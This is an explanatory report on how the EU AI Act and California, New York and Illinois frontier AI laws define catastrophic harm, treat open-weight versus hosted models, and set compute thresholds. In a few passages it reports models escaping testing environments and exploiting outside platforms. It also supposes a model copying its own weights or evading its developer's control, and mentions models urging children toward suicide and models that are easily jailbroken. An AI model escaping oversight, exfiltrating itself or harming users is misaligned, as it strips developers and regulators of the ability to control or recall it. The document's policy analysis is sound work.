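# How frontier AI laws treat catastrophic harms and models that cannot be recalled

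## The laws, and what it means for an AI model to be beyond recall

Frontier AI laws place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The European Union's AI Act covers these models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law, but Congress has not yet passed one. These laws deal with harms that ordinary product regulation rarely addresses, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model that acts outside human control. Their drafters had to decide which of these harms developers must guard against before releasing a model, and which to leave to reports, fines and lawsuits afterwards. How a model is released bears on this choice, because after some kinds of release nobody can switch it off.

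### Hosted access and open-weight release

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run or alter the model. Whether a model can be recalled therefore depends on who holds copies.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on servers that it owns or rents. People send requests through a website, and programs send them through a software interface. The servers compute and return the replies, so users never receive the model itself. The developer can therefore cut off a particular customer, screen requests, keep records of misuse, replace a faulty version overnight or close the service. Closing the service ends every user's access to the model at once.

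In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and each copy runs on the downloader's own machines with no connection back to the developer. The developer can delete the download page, but this doesn't remove existing copies, and a single remaining copy is enough for someone to start distributing the model again. A safety fix reaches a copy only if its holder chooses to install it. The holder can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and share the altered version.

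The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, that openly releasing advanced models can bring large social benefits, including for safety research, but also makes it easier for users to get around or remove the protections.

A model is recallable if its developer or a regulator can still stop all working copies. A legal power to recall a model does not make it recallable in this sense. The European Commission may now ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider cannot retrieve a file from thousands of private computers.

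A hosted model can also become impossible to recall. A thief who copies the weights from the developer's servers would have the same thing as a downloader, as would a model that copied its own weights to an outside machine. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such an escape does not necessarily put the weights out of reach, because a model that acts on an outside website while still running on its developer's servers can be stopped by shutting those servers down.

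A recent European Union law reflects the difference between the two kinds of release in its reasoning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, where the provider intended that use or failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles) suggests that providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface could track and report misuse. When users get past the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how the provider released it, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. The passage concerns image abuse, not catastrophe, but its reasoning also applies to catastrophic harms, because what a law can sensibly ask of a developer after release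 depends on what the developer still controls.

### Taking back the model, repairing the damage, measuring its size

Three questions are easily confused: whether the model can be recalled, whether the damage can be repaired, and how large the damage is. The first is about the model, and the other two are about the harm.

Suppose a terrorist group uses a hosted model to work out how to spread a pathogen, and a thousand people die. The developer disables the model the same afternoon, so the model was recallable, but the harm is enormous and irreversible. Now suppose a fraudster uses a downloaded open-weight model to trick a small firm into paying out $20,000, and the bank reverses the transfer. The damage was small and has been repaired, but nobody can recall the model.

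The size of a harm also doesn't determine whether it can be repaired. A cyberattack might destroy $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, and the owners could rebuild with the insurance money. One death is a far smaller harm by any statutory count, but no payment can repair it. Because courts still award money for deaths, irreversible harm has to mean damage that cannot be repaired, whether or not someone can be made to pay for it.

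Recalling a model prevents further harm, though it doesn't help the people already harmed. Recallability therefore matters most where misuse can be repeated. A fraudster's downloaded model will work just as well tomorrow, for the fraudster or anyone else with a copy, and many modest losses may add up to a large one.

A legislature would write a different law depending on whether it put the size of the harm, reparability or recallability first. A law based on size alone would impose the same duties for a hosted model and an open-weight model with the same abilities. A law based on reparability would focus more on deaths and lasting environmental damage than on expensive property. A law based on recallability would require more of an open-weight developer before release, even if each likely misuse was fairly minor, because the developer could not correct a mistake afterwards.

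### Rules before the event and remedies after it

In law, an ex ante rule is a duty that applies before harm occurs, and an ex post remedy is a response after an event. Requiring drivers to pass a test is an ex ante rule, and awarding damages after a crash is an ex post remedy. For frontier models, ex ante rules include duties to test a model, to write a safety plan and to protect the weights from theft. Ex post remedies include incident reports, fines, damages and orders to withdraw a model.

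The usual case for waiting is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, and one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. According to the study, California responded by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk, so that public bodies could check those claims and the evidence could be used to write later policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with disclosure, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

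The case against waiting until harm occurs is that remedies after the fact work only if someone can trace the harm to a particular model and developer, the developer has the money to pay, payment can make good the loss, and the authorities can stop the source of the harm. A catastrophe can defeat all four conditions. Damage in the tens of billions may exceed what a company owns, and the prospect of a judgment it could never pay adds little to its caution beforehand. Payment also cannot make good the loss of life. If the model is open-weight, copies can keep working even after a court judgment bankrupts the developer.

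Drawing on another recital, the European Commission warned that providers may find it harder to carry out their safety duties after releasing a model openly. Providers of the most capable models may therefore need to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models, before an open release. This argument depends on the provider's loss of control over copies, and it would hold even if an open model were expected to cause no more damage than a hosted one.

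Measures that apply before harm and measures that apply after it overlap somewhat. An incident report follows one event but may help prevent the next. A developer publishes a safety plan before any harm occurs, but the plan may still let it release whatever it likes. Classifying a law's provisions only by when they apply would therefore miss how much each one restrains developers.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

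| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties phased in over several years |
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears in final form |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
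| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 27 July 2026 | The EU's amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect |
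| 2 August 2027 | Models released in the EU before August 2025 must comply |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duties begin |

SB 1047 would have required companies that build large models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, as Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* when the state's legislature passed the bill. The governor vetoed it, but its text still shows what legislators were prepared to demand before a model's release.

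SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in force. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025 that the new disclosure duties drew on the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different provisions.

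New York and Illinois followed California's model closely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that only Illinois requires outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and its heaviest duties, the safety framework and audits, start a year later. The firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them.

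In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The European Commission used that year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still turns to these dialogues first and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance with the AI Act by other suitable means.

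The July 2026 amendments did not delay any of this. They postponed a separate part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as employment and regulated products. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before the amendments passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that such a delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and enforcement began on schedule.

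California may soon go further, though none of the current proposals is law. On 18 November 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. He attributed his change of course to the recent escapes and to companies' efforts to have AI design its own successors. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

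The state laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

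A Senate draft that surfaced in September would also override state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model. That would be a stronger rule for preventing harm in advance than any the three states have enacted. The state laws still stood in early December, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

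## Which harms the laws count as catastrophic

SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act each define the harms that most worried their drafters, and many of the duties in each law depend on that definition. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, but not how it assesses smaller ones. The two Californian definitions combine a minimum amount of damage with a list of ways a model might cause it. The European definition has no minimum, and its list of examples is open-ended.

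### Critical harm in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text Newsom vetoed, divides critical harm into four kinds. A harm counts only if a "covered model" (one of the large models the bill would have regulated), or a copy or modified version of one, caused or materially enabled it.

1. **Weapons:** someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
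2. **Cyberattacks:** attacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carried them out or gave precise instructions for them.
3. **Autonomous crime:** a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.
4. **Comparable harms:** some other grave harm to public safety and security is as severe as the first three.

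The cyberattack provision covers only attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. An attack that destroyed a film studio's archive would not qualify, however valuable the archive was.

Prosecutors cannot charge a model with a crime, so the autonomous-crime provision treats its conduct as if a person had done the same thing. The conduct counts only if that person would have committed an offence that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An innocent mistake by an AI agent would therefore not count, even if it cost $500 million, although a court would first have to decide what recklessness means for software.

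The weapons provision has no dollar threshold, so a radiological device that closed a port for a year and caused $3 billion in losses, but hurt nobody, would not meet it. Such an attack could still qualify under the catch-all for comparable harms, but developers have to guess what else a court might consider as grave as mass casualties.

The bill does not define "mass casualties." The word "casualties" ordinarily includes injured people as well as the dead, but the bill gives no number for either. It is far more exact about money, with a $500 million figure that would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

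### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 puts its definition into one long sentence, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces in full. A catastrophic risk exists only if all of these conditions hold:

- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model creates a foreseeable and material risk.
- The risk is that this activity will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion.
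- All of that harm would arise from a single incident.
- In the incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 covers deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Summaries of the law often shorten this to "50 deaths", which makes the threshold sound higher than it is.

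SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 defined a harm and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The difference matters little to a developer deciding whether a model is safe, but it means that even an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whose definition explicitly includes "storage" of a model.

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in most respects. Its dollar threshold is twice as high, and it has no catch-all. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover an attack that a criminal gang directed itself using malware written by a model. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model had given precise instructions and the target was critical infrastructure. SB 53's list of crimes is also short and omits arson, which SB 1047's general reference to the Penal Code would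 have included. SB 53 is broader in one respect, because its cyberattack provision is not limited to critical infrastructure.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, describes systemic risk without any figures. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of companies that build products on a model and supply them to users.

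The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A very unlikely event can therefore be a systemic risk if it would be severe enough, but the Act sets no threshold for severity.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples of systemic risks. Some are also on the Californian lists, such as weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. Others are negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or community. Under the recital, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the broad effects it names, so a provider cannot dismiss a danger merely because the recital omits it.

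The recital also lists factors that influence the risk, including the provider's "release and distribution strategies" and the possibility of removing a model's guardrails. The EU's reasoning therefore takes account of whether a model can be recalled, since two models with equal abilities can carry different systemic risks if one provider keeps control of the weights and the other publishes them. Neither Californian definition has a comparable passage. Recitals are not binding, however, and this one does not rank the factors. The Code of Practice has its own list of risk characteristics for providers to weigh.

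| | Critical harm (SB 1047) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Systemic risk (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the definition | A harm | A foreseeable and material risk | A risk, combining probability and severity |
| Threshold for people | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | None |
| Threshold for money | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | More than $1 billion in property | None |
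| Single incident required | No | Yes | No |
| Harms outside the list | Yes, if comparably severe | No | Yes, the list is open |
| Link to the model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Information already public | Excluded | Excluded | No express exclusion |
| Whether damage is reparable | Not a condition | Not a condition | Not a condition |

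### Public information and the model's share of the blame

Both Californian texts exclude harm from information that people could have found without the model. If a terrorist follows a recipe that a chatbot copied from a public website, the developer has added little danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, links the scope of SB 53 to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other earlier technologies. Newsom's expert group had recommended that policymakers focus on this added danger.

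The wording of the exclusion matters because much dangerous knowledge is already public but scattered across many sources. The committee gives the example of a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens. A frontier model can synthesise that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", and a hundred separate papers are arguably not similar in form to a single set of working instructions.

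SB 1047's test was instead whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from sources other than a covered model. That test is stricter on developers when the facts are public but in specialist literature that few people could find. It is more lenient when a smaller chatbot outside the bill's scope would have given the same answer, since that chatbot would have counted as a public source. SB 53 does not count any foundation model as a source, so a developer cannot excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's open-weight model gives the same information.

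Information that is already on thousands of websites cannot be recalled, and restricting one model would not change that. The exclusion leaves developers responsible for information that their own models would newly make available.

Other exclusions are narrower. Both texts exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, presumably including military operations, regardless of the death toll. The committee noted that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without this limit, a modest hack that frightened investors could have passed $1 billion in damage.

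Even where no exclusion applies, the model must have played a large enough part in the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill as it stood in March 2024, when a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to such a model. By August the legislature had replaced this test with "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 uses "materially contribute", and neither text defines its phrase.

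A trained chemist who could make a nerve agent in six months without help might make it in five with a model's advice. The model probably would not meet the early test, because the task would not be much harder without it. Whether the model "materially enabled" the harm is open to argument. "Materially contribute" is the easiest standard to satisfy, since a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring expert-level assistance and a foreseeable risk.

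The EU definition has no such causation test, but it requires that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. This has a similar effect, because a risk that any older model poses equally is hard to describe as specific to the newest ones.

### How 100 people became 50

SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries was originally 100 people, and it was first used to define which whistleblowers the bill protected. In April 2025, the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities would "result in" deaths or serious injuries among more than 100 people, or in damage above $1 billion. The harm did not have to come from a single incident.

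In July, Wiener added the disclosure duties and changed the term to "catastrophic risk". Both figures stayed the same, but "result in" became "materially contribute to", and the harm now had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, said the high threshold meant the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". This is a reason for a high threshold, but it does not explain the choice of 100.

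Winshell reported that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, raised that point with Wiener at a hearing, saying that every life is sacred and that a hundred "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later recalled that they "had to pick a number".

The California Chamber of Commerce asked the committee to have the definition "simplified and narrowed", according to the July transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Amendments on 5 September narrowed the definition in several ways, but also widened it by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50.

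The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It omits the cut to 50 and uses the new figure without giving a reason. In the September transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, attributed the final amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and others. When Winshell asked Wiener's office to explain the individual edits, a spokesperson said they could not. Bauer-Kahan's objection is the most likely explanation for the cut, but the committee's analysis does not confirm it.

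The same amendments deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which made it harder for a long series of smaller events to qualify. This may matter more than the change in the number, which made it easier for one deadly event to qualify. Suppose a model working unsupervised steals $10 million from each of 150 banks over a year. Under the July version, the $1.5 billion total could have qualified as the result of one scheme. Under the final law, someone would have to argue that the 150 thefts were a single incident, a term that SB 53 does not define.

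### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four invented cases. Because SB 53 and the AI Act define risks, each case is an event that a developer could have foreseen in the form it took.

| Case | Reparable? | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $1.2 billion cyberattack on the power grid, repaired in a month | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful oversight | Probably |
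| A pathogen release that kills 30 people and seriously injures ten | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Dangerous weights copied worldwide before anyone is hurt | No damage yet, but nobody can recall the copies | Not yet a critical harm | Yes, as a risk | Probably |
| Slow damage to public debate, with no single incident | Uncertain | Very unlikely | No | Possibly |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into several electricity companies in one operation and ruins $1.2 billion worth of equipment and data. Nobody is hurt, and the companies replace everything within a month. The damage still exceeds both Californian thresholds, because neither definition subtracts losses that the owners later make good. Under the AI Act, a provider would consider the disruption of a critical sector and how far it could spread. Elsewhere, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible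 disruption" of critical infrastructure. A grid that works again after a month might not meet that description, but the definition also covers serious harm to property.

If a small group used a model's expert guidance to release a pathogen that killed 30 people and seriously injured ten, the 40 casualties would fall short of SB 53's threshold unless the clean-up or other property loss exceeded $1 billion. A court might well have found "mass casualties" under SB 1047, and the AI Act's recital mentions both biological risks and serious consequences for public health.

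SB 53 still requires a developer to consider what its model could do. A model that can help someone release a pathogen capable of killing thousands poses a catastrophic risk under the law, even if the first attack kills 30 people. The threshold would exclude the model only if the developer could reasonably expect every such attack to stay below it.

Thieves might steal the weights of a model that can guide novices through building a chemical weapon, and copies might reach private machines in dozens of countries within days. If no one had used the copies yet, SB 1047 would not have counted this as a critical harm. However, the bill listed the theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

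Under SB 53, copies of a stolen model may present a catastrophic risk immediately, because the definition does not require an injury. But the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, a condition that was not in the July draft. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told Winshell that the theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities, because the injuries come afterwards. Her objection is strongest for a model that nobody can recall, because a warning would be most useful before the first injury. In the EU, the spread of the copies and the ease of removing their guardrails would both count towards systemic risk.

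Cheap persuasive text from many models could fill forums and news sites over several years, until people no longer trusted what they read. This harm would have no specific date, and nobody could put a figure on the loss. SB 53 would not apply, because there would be no single incident and none of its three routes would fit. SB 1047's catch-all required a grave harm to public safety and security, and a court would have had to read those words very broadly to include this one.

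The California Assembly committee warned in both of its papers that AI persuasion at scale "could undermine democratic institutions", but the definition it analysed does not include this danger. The EU's recital does include it, by referring to democratic processes and disinformation. The European Commission's emphasis has shifted somewhat. In December 2024 it gave disinformation at scale as one of its examples of systemic risk, while its version from early 2025 mentions only weapons and problems of control, although the recital still names disinformation.

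SB 53 measures harm by size, so it counts the cyberattack as catastrophic even though the companies fully repaired the damage, but not the pathogen that killed 30 people. A law based on whether harm can be repaired would do the opposite. SB 53's drafters did give lives more weight than property, setting the thresholds at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, which equates each person with $20 million. But the two thresholds apply separately, so an event that killed 30 people and caused $900 million in damage would still not count as catastrophic.

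Deaths that occur one at a time are even harder to bring within SB 53. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called this catastrophic for the family but said it "may or may not fall into the definitions". The text suggests that it usually would not, because each death would be a separate incident, and the total could pass 50 over several years without any of them qualifying.

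### What a number can and cannot do

A company that faces penalties for mishandling catastrophic risk can reasonably expect to know what the term means. Numerical thresholds give developers some certainty about their obligations, because "more than 50 people" is clearer than "significant impact". Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises the terms of the EU definition as unclear and partly redundant. He argues that "high-impact" and "significant impact" can cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far its effects on the market must extend.

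A high threshold also keeps a law narrow, which can help it pass and lets the regulator concentrate on a few dangers. Wiener told the July hearing that other bills dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that SB 53 was about "more catastrophic risks". On this view, smaller harms may matter too, but the definition can leave them to other laws, including ordinary criminal law and product liability.

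A numerical threshold, however, provides less certainty than it seems to when it applies to a forecast. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but not whether the resulting attack would hurt 45 people or 55, because that depends on the pathogen, the weather, the crowd and the hospitals. Victims are easy to count after an event, so an exact figure suits remedies imposed after the harm better than rules that apply beforehand.

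Developers can treat the figures as an order of magnitude. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. One such threshold might be the ability to guide a non-expert through building a weapon, and for that it hardly matters whether the law specifies 50 people or 100. This may be why the legislature could halve the number so late without explanation. The requirement of a single incident has more effect on what a developer must assess, because a model that enables thousands of modest frauds may never cause close to $1 billion in losses in any one of them.

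## Which models are covered

A duty to test a model before release works only if the developer knows in time that the duty applies. The laws therefore need a trigger, a fact about the model or the company that the developer can establish early and with little dispute. The definitions of harm can't serve as the trigger, because the tests are meant to find out, among other things, whether a model could help someone kill 50 people. SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act all use training compute as a trigger, meaning the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model.

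### Why the laws count operations

Training compute rises with both the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, and models with more of both have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission prefers it because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

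Developers can also predict how much computation training will take. One method in the guidelines is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Under the guidelines' assumptions, 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and nearly eight months to perform 10^26.

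A test score would measure danger more directly, but a model must exist before it can be tested. According to the AI Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, so an early trigger matters more for them.

### Three ways to set the trigger

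SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Lower figures applied to fine-tuned versions of covered models. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted larger training runs. On the same H100 assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost $112 million at $2 an hour but only $84 million at $1.50, which is below the bill's cost threshold.

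Under SB 53, any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, regardless of how much the training cost. The total number of operations includes those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past this threshold.

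The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly's privacy committee added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, and later amendments raised the figure. Revenue shows which developers can afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A start-up with billions in investment and little revenue would owe only the lighter duties, even if it planned to give its model's weights away.

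The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, but it creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Because providers plan their computing in advance, the guidelines say they should estimate the amount before the main training run, so they may have to give notice before training ends.

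A provider can contest the presumption when it gives notice, usually by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it treats them as ways to manage a systemic risk that still exists. On that reasoning, a provider could not avoid classification just by promising to keep its model on its own servers and monitor its users.

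The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Neither Californian text lets an official designate an individual model this way.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
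|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties only | None |
| Can a developer contest coverage of a model above the threshold? | No special procedure | No special procedure | Yes |
| Can an official add a single model below it? | No | No | Yes, by designation |
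| Who can change the compute threshold? | A state agency, with a board's approval | The legislature | The European Commission |

### Estimating a model's compute

A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute without any knowledge of the chips:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter in use to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

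Consider a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's. It would also be close enough to the EU threshold for estimation error to matter. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgment, the true figure is within 30% of it, so a model reported at 1.2 × 10^25 might have taken 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

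The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission refers to total parameters because it states the rule for "dense" models, which use all of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations when counting only active parameters. Using the total count would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the EU threshold.

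Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from July 2024, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. Training its 405 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
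| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

These estimates cover the main training run. DeepSeek-V3 would have come within the EU presumption only if later training had tripled its total. The EU count also includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. It leaves out the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, so a small model can benefit from a very large training run that does not count towards its total.

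The two real models cannot be recalled, yet both fall below California's threshold. Training compute also doesn't indicate how well a model's safeguards hold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 fell below SB 53's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether release matters to coverage

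None of the compute, cost or revenue tests depends on how a developer will release a model. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for use, modification or copying, so it covers both hosted access and open-weight release. The AI Act is more explicit, defining a general-purpose model by what it can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, capabilities on tests, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. None of them is about whether the provider keeps control of the weights. The annex presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A hosted service can count its account holders, but people can download and share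 model weights without registering, so the measure may understate the reach of the models that are hardest to recall.

One recital in the Act goes further than the Act's criteria, suggesting that thresholds "could take into account" how the provider will place a model on the market. The Commission might therefore set a lower compute threshold for models whose weights a provider intends to publish, though a recital cannot oblige it to.

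Another recital explains the two-week notice by stating that early information is especially important when a provider plans an open-source release. Whether a model can be recalled thus helps explain the deadline for notice, but not which providers must give it.

### Newsom's objection to size thresholds

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system and none to risky uses of a small model.

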